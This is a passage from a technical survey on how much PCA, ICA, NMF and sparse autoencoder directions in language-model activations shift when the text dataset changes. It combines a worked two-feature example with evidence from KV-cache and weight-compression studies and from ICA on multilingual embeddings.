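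Changing the training text appears to alter an SAE's directions much more than changing the seed does, though the direct evidence comes from one small model. Neither that comparison nor the Qwen study included PCA, ICA or NMF, so there is no baseline for the loss of 5.7 to 6.7 points in variance explained. A PCA basis with a fixed number of components, fitted to either the Pile or the chat activations and tested on the other, might lose just as much.

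## A worked example: the same network seen through two datasets

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how each method should respond when the text changes and the network does not. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and that the network writes two features into it, a question feature along 0° and a code feature along 60°. Each activation is then

$$a=s_q u_q+s_c u_c,\qquad u_q=(1,0),\quad u_c=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

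The amounts $s_q$ and $s_c$ vary from token to token, independently of each other. In dataset A, posts from a general help forum, $s_q$ has variance 4 and $s_c$ has variance 1. In dataset B, a set of programming exercises, the variances are swapped. Everything else is the same, including the two directions, which the network determines.

Both datasets fill the same plane, so any two non-parallel directions in it can reconstruct every activation in either dataset. More generally, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that a factorization without constraints is never unique, because $ZD$ equals $(ZQ^{-1})(QD)$ for any invertible matrix $Q$. Accurate reconstruction therefore cannot identify the directions at 0° and 60°. Each method needs a further rule to choose its directions, and they will change with the dataset if that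 rule depends on a property that differs between datasets.

### Principal components

Because the amounts are independent, each feature adds its own term to the covariance matrix:

$$S=\sigma_q^2\,u_qu_q^\top+\sigma_c^2\,u_cu_c^\top$$

$$S_A=\begin{pmatrix}4.25&0.43\\0.43&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_B=\begin{pmatrix}2.00&1.73\\1.73&3.00\end{pmatrix}$$

In two dimensions, the angle $\theta$ of the first component satisfies $\tan 2\theta=2S_{12}/(S_{11}-S_{22})$. This gives about 7° for dataset A and 53° for dataset B, a difference of 46°. In each dataset, the first component lies about 7° from the feature with the larger variance, toward the other feature. The second components must be perpendicular to the first, so they lie at about 97° and 143°, and the network writes no feature in either direction.

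How serious this change looks depends on the measure. The subspace overlap is 1, because both dictionaries span the plane. The matched cosine is 0.72, and the best pairing matches the first component of one dataset with the second component of the other. A dictionary fitted to A explains all the variance in B if it keeps both components, but only 49 percent if it keeps just the first. The first component fitted to B itself explains 86 percent.

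The components turn because PCA's directions have to be at right angles and the features are not, so more data would not reduce the turn. If the code feature pointed along 90°, the components would line up with the features in both datasets and would only swap order. Correlation between the amounts of the two features also turns the components. In dataset A, a correlation of 0.5 moves the first component from 7° to 15°.

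A theorem by Davis and Kahan limits how far a component can turn. In the version of Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, let $S$ have eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, let $v_j$ be its $j$-th component, and let $v_j'$ be the $j$-th component of another covariance matrix $S'$. Then

$$\sin\angle(v_j,v_j')\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|S'-S\|_{\text{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

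The numerator contains the largest change in variance along any single direction. The denominator is the gap between the component's eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour. (For the first component, only the gap below it counts.)

Both datasets have eigenvalues 4.30 and 0.70, so the gap is 3.61. The largest change in variance between them is 2.60, which gives a bound of 1.44 on the sine of the angle the component turns. A sine can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit the turn. The bound is useful when the text changes less. If the variances go from (4, 1) to (3.5, 1.5), the largest change is 0.43 and the bound is 0.24. The component turns by 5.7°, which has a sine of 0.10.

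The original theorem has no factor of 2 but requires eigenvalues from both matrices. For A and B it gives 0.72, which is the sine of 46°. So 46° is the largest turn that a change of this size in the covariance can produce, given these eigenvalues.

The bound's dependence on the gap explains why components with nearly equal variances are fragile. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to the strength of a signal and the change in the matrix to noise. If the gap were 0.5 instead of 3.61, the bound would be uninformative even for the milder change. Yu and his co-authors also prove a version for groups of components, which depends only on the gaps between the group and its neighbours. Ten components with nearly equal variances may therefore rotate freely among themselves while the space they span stays almost fixed.

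Sharper bounds exist, but they suit sampling noise better than a change of dataset. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) points out that the classical bound guarantees a small rotation of the eigenvectors only if the eigenvalue gap is about ten times the change in the matrix. It proves a bound for smaller gaps that works well when the change is unrelated to the original matrix. New text mostly rescales the same features that produced the original covariance, so the change is closely related to the original matrix.

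### Independent components

ICA recovers 0° and 60° from both datasets, provided that at most one feature is Gaussian. This follows from a theorem that Pierre Comon proved in 1994. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, states it for data $a=Ms$, where $M$ is a fixed invertible matrix and the entries of $s$ are independent and not constant, and at most one is Gaussian. If the data can also be written with another invertible matrix and independent entries, that matrix has the same columns as $M$, apart from their order, sign and length. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the theorem to concept directions in a network's embeddings.

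Changing a feature's variance only changes the length of its column, which the theorem doesn't determine. The whitening step differs between A and B because each dataset has its own covariance matrix, but this difference disappears when ICA undoes the whitening to map its directions back into activation space.

If both features were Gaussian, the ICA result would be arbitrary, whatever their variances. Whitened Gaussian data look the same from every angle, so, as Forré notes, every rotation fits the observed distribution equally well.

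Changes in which features occur together are more damaging. Suppose each feature is present with strength 1 on 5 percent of tokens and absent on the rest. Independent features would occur together on 0.25 percent of tokens. On a programming forum, where many questions concern code, they might occur together on 1 percent, which gives a correlation of 0.16. An ICA that maximizes total kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the scores are, then returns directions at 3.8° and 56.2°. If the features occur together on 2.5 percent of tokens, the correlation is 0.47 and ICA returns directions at 30° and 120°. Its scores now measure the sum of the two features and the difference between them.

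Whitening causes the error by forcing the scores to be uncorrelated. The true amounts are correlated, so no rotation of the whitened data can recover both, whatever measure of non-Gaussianity ICA uses. *Blind source separation for imaging* (2026) describes the same problem for signals from nearby scatterers, where whitening makes the estimated mixing matrix unitary (a pure rotation, for real numbers) even if the true one is not. According to *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014), applying ICA to data that are not a linear mixture of independent sources is "a gamble with no guarantees".

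But ICA does not need full independence. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that the directions remain identifiable in general under pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing the amount of one feature does not change the expected amount of any other. They also show that dropping this condition for even one pair of features generally makes the directions no longer unique. Under the condition, two features can be strong at the same time, as long as their signs are unrelated.

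The relaxation may not help much with activations. In most accounts, a feature is either absent or present in some positive amount. If two such features occur together more often than chance, their amounts are correlated, which violates the condition. ICA should therefore be stable when features become more or less common, but unstable when they start to occur together more often than chance.

### Nonnegative factors

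Now suppose that the amounts cannot be negative and that each feature sometimes occurs alone. All activations then lie in the wedge between 0° and 60°. NMF needs two factors whose own wedge covers the data and stays within the quadrant from 0° to 90°, where both entries are nonnegative. One factor has to lie at 0°. The other can lie anywhere from 60° to 90°, because

$$s_qu_q+s_cu_c=(s_q+\varepsilon s_c)\,u_q+s_c\,(u_c-\varepsilon u_q)$$

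for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ½. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the second factor lies at 74°, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ it lies at 90°. The reconstruction is exact each time, and all the amounts stay nonnegative. So the second factor can move by 30° with no change in the network or even in the dataset. Two runs of NMF on the same text could differ this much if they started from different points.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives an exact test for whether a factorization with two factors is unique. Each direction must have a positive entry where the other has a zero, and each factor's amount must be positive on some activation where the other's is zero. In the example, the amounts meet this requirement but the directions don't, because $u_c$ has no zero entry.

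For more than two factors, most uniqueness results start from separability. The amounts are separable if every feature occurs alone in at least one activation. The idea comes from satellite imaging. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) recounts that it is known there as the pure-pixel assumption, which means that for each material on the ground, some pixel shows only that material.

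Separable amounts alone do not make NMF unique, as the example shows. It is unique if the directions are separable too, meaning that each feature has an entry of the activation that no other feature contributes to. In two dimensions, the feature directions would have to be exactly 0° and 90°. Gillis and Rajkó also describe a weaker sufficient condition, which requires the vectors in both factors to be spread widely enough over the nonnegative region, but checking it is NP-hard in general. Both factors are unlikely to meet this condition in practice, according to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022).

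This weakness led researchers to add criteria, such as a sparsity penalty or a preference for the smallest wedge. Either would give the correct answer in this example. With unit-length factors, the amounts of the two factors needed to represent one unit of the code feature add up to 1 if the second factor lies at 60° and 1.37 if it lies at 90°, so a small penalty on the total selects 60°. Sparsity makes the directions less arbitrary here, contrary to the idea that it is what makes a dictionary unstable.

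Both criteria still need the dataset to contain pure examples. If the code feature never occurs without at least an equal amount of the question feature, the data end at 30°, and the smallest-wedge criterion places the second factor there. Convex NMF, whose factors are averages of activations, would also return 30°. Basic NMF could place the factor anywhere from 30° to 90°. The range is even wider for semi-NMF, since its factors can lie outside the quadrant.

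### Sparse autoencoders with two latents and with one

An SAE with two latents can recover both features from either dataset. Its encoder can compute $s_q$ and $s_c$ exactly, and its penalty on total activity favours the smallest wedge that covers the data, as in sparse NMF. That wedge runs from 0° to 60° whether the variances are (4, 1) or (1, 4). This assumes that each feature sometimes occurs alone, that the penalty is weak enough for accurate reconstruction to take priority, and that training finds the best solution.

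Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran a similar experiment with two features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The probability of one feature depended on whether the other was present. SAEs with two latents recovered both features perfectly, whether they tended to occur together or apart.

An SAE with one latent can't give each feature its own direction. If the features are rare and the penalty is weak, its best direction is close to the one along which activations have the largest average squared length, which is nearly the first principal component. The latent would therefore lie near 7° in dataset A and near 53° in dataset B. An SAE with too few latents can depend on feature frequency as strongly as PCA does, and for the same reason.

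Chanin and colleagues found what this argument implies for orthogonal features. When one feature occurred on 25 percent of samples and the other, independently, on 20 percent, a single latent learned only the more common feature. The decoder bias absorbed the average contribution of the other feature.

When the two features were correlated, the single latent mixed them. If the less common feature occurred only with the more common one, the latent's cosine similarity with the less common feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the more common one. If the features tended to occur apart, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss. When one feature required the other, a mixture of the two gave the lowest loss with or without a sparsity penalty. A high penalty did prevent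 hedging between features with a weak positive correlation.

They also looked for hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536. Real SAEs may therefore behave partly like the one-latent case, which fits the explanation that the Pile SAE lacks a refusal latent because its capacity is limited.

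An SAE with enough latents has a different weakness, which does come from sparsity. If the code feature only occurs together with the question feature, the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by using the code latent for the combination and leaving the question latent off. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. If the two features are present in equal amounts, the code latent would move from 60° to 30°.

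### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give general conditions for recovering a sparse dictionary. Let the columns of $M$ be $m$ feature directions, and let each activation be $Ms$ for a vector $s$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries, where $k<m$. The directions must satisfy

$$Ms=Ms'\ \Rightarrow\ s=s'\qquad\text{for all } s,s' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

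so that no activation has two different sparse descriptions. The dataset must also contain enough examples of every combination of $k$ features. If the amounts are random, $k+1$ examples of each combination are enough. Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ of them active is then the same, up to order and scale. The theorem allows more features than dimensions, unlike the one for ICA.

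With two features, $k$ has to be 1. The condition then only requires that the two directions are not parallel, and one activation of each feature is enough. If every activation lies at either 0° or 60° and the dictionary may use only one direction at a time, it has to contain both directions, regardless of their variances. If both features can be active at once and the dictionary may use two directions, any pair of directions works, so the limit on active latents no longer determines which directions the dictionary contains.

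Consistent with this, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover the true features as sparsity becomes extreme, because nearly every input then contains only one feature. The theorem also requires limits on how the features overlap.

Real dictionaries are trained on far too little data to meet the sampling requirement. The Qwen SAEs had 32,768 latents. If only two were active at a time, there would be about 537 million possible pairs, and three examples of each would take 1.6 billion activations, four times as many as the SAEs were trained on. They used around 60 latents per token, which allows vastly more combinations. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed with less data, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

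*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a newer result that covers only combinations that occur in the data. It shows that the directions and amounts are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, directions that occur together are sufficiently distinct, and the combinations are varied enough that no two features always appear together. These conditions depend partly on the text, so the same network could satisfy them on one dataset and violate them on another. The paper also proves that the amounts can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is perfectly stable.

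### Predictions

The predictions below apply to the two-feature network. For NMF and the SAEs, the amounts are nonnegative.

| Method | Features become more or less common | Features begin to occur together | Code feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Turns, here from 7° to 53°; only the order changes if features are at right angles | Turns, here from 7° to 15° at a correlation of 0.5 | First component moves to 0°; the second carries no variance |
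| ICA | Stays at 0° and 60° | Turns if the amounts become correlated, up to 30° and 120° here | Finds only 0° |
| NMF | No systematic change, but the code factor can lie anywhere from 60° to 90° | No systematic change unless the code feature stops occurring alone; the range then widens | Code factor is arbitrary |
| SAE with two latents | Stays at 0° and 60° | Stays unless the code feature stops occurring alone; the code latent then moves toward 30° | One latent at 0°; the other is spare |
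| SAE with one latent | Follows the heavier feature, from about 7° to 53° | Mixes the two features | Moves to 0° |

No method can find a feature that the dataset lacks, so a missing feature is little evidence about the role of sparsity. Comparing two datasets that contain the same features in different proportions is more informative. PCA should change more between them than an SAE with enough latents. If the SAE changes just as much, a likely cause is that it has too few latents.

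These predictions are least certain for ICA. If a language model represents more features than its layers have dimensions, Comon's theorem no longer applies, and ICA has to omit some features or blend them, as the one-latent SAE does. Which features it omits or blends could then depend on how often they occur.

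## Principal components computed from different text collections

In the two-feature network, the principal components rotate when new text changes how common each feature is. Most of the evidence on whether this happens in real language models comes from engineers who use PCA to make the models run more efficiently. They fit the components to a small sample of text, called the calibration dataset, and then test the resulting model on other text.

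### Attention keys in eleven models

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much the head draws on that earlier token. Keys are activations, with 128 entries per head in most of the models below. A model stores the keys of all earlier tokens and reads them again at every step, so representing them with fewer numbers saves time.

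Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Loki*, ran 11 language models on three English collections: WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), C4 (web pages) and BookCorpus (books). They applied PCA to the keys of each head separately and counted how many components held 90 percent of the variance. With eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$, this count is

$$\text{rank}_{90}=\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\ \ge\ 0.9\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\Big\}$$

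It averaged about 80 of the 128 dimensions. It was lower in the first layers of most models, but each layer's value was consistent across the three collections.

They then used the components to speed up attention with a method called Loki, which computes approximate scores from the leading components, selects the earlier tokens that score highest, and computes exact attention for those tokens only. The main setting uses a quarter of the components (32 of 128) and a quarter of the tokens. Loki performed consistently whether the components came from WikiText-103 (a larger set of Wikipedia articles), C4 or BookCorpus, and Singhania and colleagues conclude that the components generalize.

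That conclusion is reasonable for speeding up attention, but neither result shows that the components themselves stayed the same. The rank depends only on the eigenvalues, which were the same for both datasets in the two-feature example even though the first component turned by 46°. The rank also reveals little about the subspaces. Two random 80-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.63, and no two can have an overlap below 0.4.

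The performance test depends only on the space that the leading components span. If the columns of $P$ are these components, the approximate score of query $q$ and key $k$ is $q^\top PP^\top k$, which doesn't change when the components rotate among themselves. Even a change in the space could have little effect, because Loki uses the approximate scores only to select tokens. In Llama-2-7B, keeping 16 components instead of 32 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 5.22 to 5.30, but average accuracy on six tasks fell from 43.5 to 37.1 percent.

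The three collections are also fairly similar. Encyclopaedia articles, web pages and books differ in subject and style, but all consist mostly of ordinary English prose. The comparison included no collection of code, chat or text in other languages.

### Rotary embedding and token positions

Singhania and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the stage at which they collected the keys. Many recent language models use rotary position embedding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. PCA can use the keys from before or after this rotation.

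For Llama-2-7B, Loki's perplexity was about the same whether the components were fitted before or after the rotation. For Llama-3-8B, it was 5.66 with components fitted before the rotation and 11.45 with components fitted after it, compared with 5.57 for full attention. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 4.92 and 6.54, compared with 4.91. The components were fitted on WikiText-103 and tested on WikiText-2, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the higher perplexities.

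The authors conjecture that PCA after the rotation captures patterns tied to token positions in the calibration data. To see how this could happen, suppose that before the rotation, one pair of key entries has mean zero and varies only along the direction at 0°. If the positions in the calibration passages rotate the pair by angles spread evenly from 0° to 60°, the leading component lies at 30°. If the passages are twice as long, the angles spread from 0° to 120° and the leading component moves to 60°, although the network and the kind of text stay the same.

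Only slowly rotating pairs behave this way. Zhang (2026) notes in *SAKI-RoPE* that averaging the query covariance over many rotations gives the fast pairs equal variance in every direction, while the slowest pairs keep their structure.

The conjecture still needs a test, because the rotation also raises the rank of the keys in most models. The same 32 components then capture less of the variance, which could hurt performance even if the calibration text matched the test text perfectly. One test would be to fit the components to the test passages themselves. If performance remained poor, a mismatch in positions could not be the main cause. If the conjecture is right, the components can depend on the length of the calibration passages as well as on the passages' content.

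### From prose to code and between languages

Zhang tested a larger change of text. He fitted 32 components to the keys of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,096 tokens of either literature, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, or Python standard library source code. He then measured recall, the share of the 64 tokens with the highest exact attention scores that the approximate scores also selected. The figures are medians over all heads.

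| Text tested | Components fitted to the same text | Components fitted to literature |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Darwin | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Python code | 0.744 | 0.617 |

Components fitted to literature missed 22 percent more of the important tokens in Darwin than components fitted to Darwin. On code, they missed 50 percent more. The SAEs for Qwen left 30 to 35 percent more variance unexplained on unfamiliar text. Missed tokens and unexplained variance are different quantities, so the comparison doesn't show which method depends more on its dataset.

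Part of the loss is probably sampling noise. The components in the middle column were fitted to the test passage itself, which gave them an advantage over components from any other passage, even one of the same kind. Sample size also mattered. Using only the first 512 tokens of the literature passage lowered recall on literature from 0.748 to 0.694, a drop about as large as the 0.052 lost on Darwin.

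Sampling noise is less likely to explain the whole loss of 0.127 on code. The loss on Darwin includes the effects of both a new passage and a moderate change of genre. If a new passage causes about as much loss in code as in prose, at least 0.075 of the loss on code comes from the larger change in the kind of text.

Zhang also estimated how many eigenvalues were clearly above the level expected from sampling noise. The median head had 15, so many of its 32 components were not clearly distinguishable from noise. They were still useful, since PCA's recall fell at every sample size when he replaced the eigenvalues in the noise range with their average.

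In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) provide a less direct test using text in different languages. They fitted subspaces to residual-stream activations for competition mathematics problems in 11 languages. They then ran the same models on MGSM, a separate set of school mathematics problems, and measured how much of the change in activations caused by translating a problem lay within each subspace. At the layers where their two language-based methods captured least, ten ordinary principal components captured 26.5 percent of this change for one model and 34.6 percent for another.

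Ten random directions would have captured well under 1 percent, so the leading components clearly transferred between the two sets of problems. But both sets contain mathematics in the same languages, and the result doesn't show how much more ten components fitted to MGSM itself would have captured.

### Removing directions from the residual stream

Loki keeps every key and uses PCA only to select among them. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses PCA to shrink the network permanently, which makes performance more sensitive to the choice of components. Rotating the residual stream leaves the network's output unchanged if the neighbouring weight matrices are adjusted to match. SliceGPT uses this property to rotate each block's activations onto their principal components, then deletes the trailing components and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

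*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as uncentred PCA, because SliceGPT doesn't subtract the mean activation first. If $x$ is an activation and the columns of $U$ are the directions to delete, the method chooses

$$\min_{U^\top U=I}\ \operatorname{tr}(U^\top C\,U),\qquad C=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

so it deletes the directions with the smallest average squared amounts in the calibration data.

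Ashkboos and colleagues used two calibration datasets, WikiText-2 and Alpaca (a collection of instructions with answers). The table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and common-sense benchmarks after they removed 30 percent of the dimensions, with no further training.

| Model | Original | WikiText-2 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 60.7% | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| OPT 66B | 66.2% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
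| Llama-2 7B | 69.0% | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 71.8% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 76.6% | 66.1% | 71.7% |

Alpaca gave better results than WikiText-2 for all five models, by 0.8 points for OPT 66B and by 5.6 to 7.2 points for the Llama-2 models. The advantage also depended on the benchmark. With Llama-2 7B, Alpaca was 12 points better on an easy science test, but WikiText-2 was 1.5 points better on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. The difference between the two calibration sets was therefore not only one of quality. Alpaca also worked better for retraining the sliced models, which the authors attributed to its similarity to the benchmarks. That similarity may also explain why the components computed from Alpaca gave better results.

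The effect is notable because each subspace retains 70 percent of the dimensions, so any two overlap by at least 0.57. The difference in accuracy must come from the remaining directions, although errors can accumulate across layers.

Differences in their spectra may explain why Llama-2 was more sensitive than the largest OPT model. Ashkboos and colleagues found that variance was spread more evenly over the components in Llama-2 7B than in OPT 6.7B. This leaves smaller gaps between eigenvalues, so different text could more easily change which directions are deleted. But deletion also loses more information when the spectrum is flatter, whatever the calibration set, and the data don't separate these two effects.

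The experiments also show that numerical precision can matter even though PCA has no random seed. With 128 calibration sequences, Llama-2 70B had a perplexity of 5.42 after the 30 percent cut with eigenvectors computed in double precision, and 8.75 with eigenvectors computed in single precision.

### Compressing weight matrices with calibration data

A related group of methods compresses each weight matrix into a product of two thinner matrices. In the basic version, the aim is to preserve the matrix's outputs on the calibration data. Let the columns of $X$ be the calibration activations that enter a weight matrix $W$. The best replacement of rank $r$ is

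$$\arg\min_{\operatorname{rank}(W')\le r}\|WX-W'X\|_F^2=U_rU_r^\top W$$

where the columns of $U_r$ are the leading $r$ left singular vectors of $WX$. These are the uncentred principal components of the outputs, so this kind of compression amounts to PCA of the activations that the matrix produces.

The choice between two ordinary English collections can greatly affect the result. *FLRC* (2025) reports the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B after 10 percent compression with SVD-LLM, a method of this kind. Calibrating on WikiText-2 gave a perplexity of 14.7 on WikiText-2 and 48.0 on C4, while calibrating on C4 gave 38.0 on WikiText-2 and 29.6 on C4. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.8 on WikiText-2 and 11.3 on C4.

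Loki performed consistently across calibration datasets that included C4 and another set of Wikipedia articles. Loki and SVD-LLM were tested on different models, but SVD-LLM is also a more severe test because it discards part of every output and passes only the rest to later layers. Loki's consistent performance may therefore mainly show that its token selection tolerates changes in the components.

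*LowRankArena* (2026) provides a baseline for the sampling noise in results like these. It compressed Llama-3.1-8B with SVD-LLM, calibrating on three different samples of WikiText-2, and scored how much of the original model's quality remained. The score was 0.521, with a spread of 0.0025 across samples. Calibrating on two other collections gave scores of 0.503 and 0.492, which are lower by 7 to 12 times the spread. At least for this model and method, sampling noise is too small to explain the effect of the dataset.

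Changing the text collection sometimes has a modest absolute effect. When *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) calibrated compression of Llama 3-8B on the web collection FineWeb instead of WikiText-2, accuracy rose from 43.7 to 45.2 percent with the basic version of its method and from 49.9 to 51.2 percent with the full version.

Calibration data can also change which components appear important when the components stay fixed. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) kept all the components of one weight matrix in LLaMA-7B and used gradients to measure how much the output depended on each. The output depended more on some components for Wikipedia text and on others for mathematical word problems. A method that keeps only the most important components could therefore retain different ones for the two kinds of text.

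### When a few tokens determine the first component

PCA of the residual stream can look more stable than it is. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, including 97 percent in GPT-2 and 70 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

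Suppose that ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, with at most 0.1 along any direction. One token in 500, whatever the subject, also carries a fixed vector of length 100. This vector adds a variance of about 20 along its own direction, or 95 percent of the total. If a second text collection contains the large vector equally often but has completely different ordinary activations, the covariance changes by at most 0.1 in any direction. Because the first eigenvalue gap is almost 20, the bound of Yu and colleagues limits the rotation of the first component to about 0.6°. It gives no similar guarantee for the second and later components.

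The first principal component should be stable across datasets because the network produces the same large vector for almost any input. Comparing only that component would therefore suggest that PCA hardly depends on its dataset, even if PCA finds different concepts in different text. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work showing that massive activations can be mostly independent of the input. They did not measure the first component's stability across datasets, which is inferred here from this mechanism.

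Summary measures have the same problem. If the first component holds 97 percent of the variance, the rank at 90 percent is 1 for any text with the same massive activations. Variance explained is also misleading. If the first component has share $w_1$ of the variance and a dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is approximately

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{EV}}{1-w_1}$$

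where EV is the variance explained overall. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of all variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A PCA basis from the wrong dataset could score just as well overall.

The same component can make SAEs look less stable. Under a TopK limit, an SAE can reconstruct it with one latent, or with several that partly align with it and whose other parts cancel out. SAEs trained from different seeds use different combinations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most for the model's predictions had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training, the share of top latents with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share stayed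 at 44–68 percent, so massive activations explain why the most important latents are unstable but not why SAEs in general are.

A fair comparison of PCA with SAEs should therefore treat the first component separately. In some models, excluding the first token of each passage is enough. This reduced the first component's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 percent. SliceGPT is less affected because it scales every activation to the same length before PCA, which limits the influence of any single token.

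An unusual token can also be too rare for PCA to capture. Many attention heads give the first token of a passage, called an attention sink, a large share of their attention regardless of its content. Zhang fitted principal components to the keys of Llama-3.1-8B and used them to select 128 tokens from passages of about 32,000. The selection kept the sink 99 percent of the time with components fitted to the first 512 tokens, but only 47 percent of the time with components fitted to the whole passage.

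The sink's key always adds just one row to the matrix, so its share of the variance shrinks as the passage grows. Fitting the components to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 worsened perplexity from 10.7 to 29.6. Always keeping the first four tokens removed the problem. Kissane and colleagues also attributed the Pile SAE's missing refusal latent to rarity, but PCA lost the sink without any sparsity penalty.

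### Direct comparisons of subspaces

The compression results show that the dataset matters to PCA, but they don't show how far the components turn. Performance on a task is a poor substitute for measuring the angle between subspaces. Salfati (2026), in *Quantization Dominates Rank Reduction for KV-Cache Compression*, compressed the vectors that GPT-2 stores for attention, keeping 32 dimensions per head. A correction to the PCA basis changed the subspace overlap by only 1 to 2 percent but lowered perplexity from 104.1 to 93.9, so a small turn can have a large effect. In Loki, dropping half the components barely changed perplexity.

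A limited search found no study that reports principal angles between PCA subspaces fitted to plain activations from different text collections. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contains the closest measurement, a comparison of four-dimensional subspaces across medicine, code, finance and sports. These subspaces come from contrasts between activations, such as those for different personas, so a change of domain may affect them differently from ordinary principal components.

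The average overlap between domains was 0.51 for personas, 0.80 for style and 0.46 for topic. Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of 0.0008. For personas, the overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.55 across the six pairs of domains. An overlap of 0.51 could mean that all four principal angles are about 44°, or that two dimensions are nearly identical and the other two nearly perpendicular. The subspaces are closely related but far from identical in either case. Comparing two samples from the same domain would show how much of the difference is due to the domain.

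*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) computed subspaces for several model behaviours from contrasts between activations, and found that they were stable when the data was resampled. If the persona subspaces are similarly stable, most of the difference between domains comes from the domains themselves rather than from sampling noise. But ordinary principal components may be less stable, especially the later ones, where the gaps between eigenvalues are small.

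The missing measurement, the principal angles between components from different collections, would take little computing. Singhania and colleagues had already computed the components of 11 models on three collections, and comparing two sets takes one small matrix product and a singular value decomposition per head. Splitting each collection in half would show how much the components differ from sampling alone, and adding code and chat would show whether the angles grow when the text changes more.

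## Independent components across languages, models and corpora

Judging by the two-feature network, independent components should keep their directions when features become more or less common, and change direction when features begin to occur together. The best-known evidence on their stability comes from word embeddings, which are tables with one vector per word. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that ICA recovers much the same components from the embeddings of different languages, while PCA does not. Their main comparisons are between different models rather than different samples, so they are only indirect evidence about dataset dependence.

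### Matching components between languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran PCA and ICA separately on the embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. The embeddings came from fastText, which learns a 300-dimensional vector for each word, and each language had its own training text.

The vectors of two languages lie in unrelated spaces, so a cosine between an English component and a Spanish one means nothing. The scores are comparable, however, because a dictionary links the words. For 11,965 translation pairs $(e,f)$ of an English and a Spanish word, they computed

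$$\rho_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}\big(s_i(e),\,s_j(f)\big)$$

where $s_i(e)$ is the score of word $e$ on English component $i$ and $s_j(f)$ is the score of word $f$ on Spanish component $j$. They then paired the components greedily, starting with the highest correlation.

With ICA, the 100 best-matched pairs had clearly positive correlations, and most other pairs had correlations close to zero. The shared components included first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. With PCA, the matched pairs had weaker correlations, and many unmatched components were correlated too.

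A translation test measures the difference by counting how often the foreign word nearest to an English word in the matched coordinates is its correct translation. The figures are averages over five European languages.

| Embeddings | ICA | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 19.5% | 0.9% |
| Trained separately, then randomly distorted | 18.6% | 0.6% |
| Aligned across languages in advance | 43.3% | 2.1% |
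| Aligned in advance, then randomly distorted | 43.3% | 0.4% |

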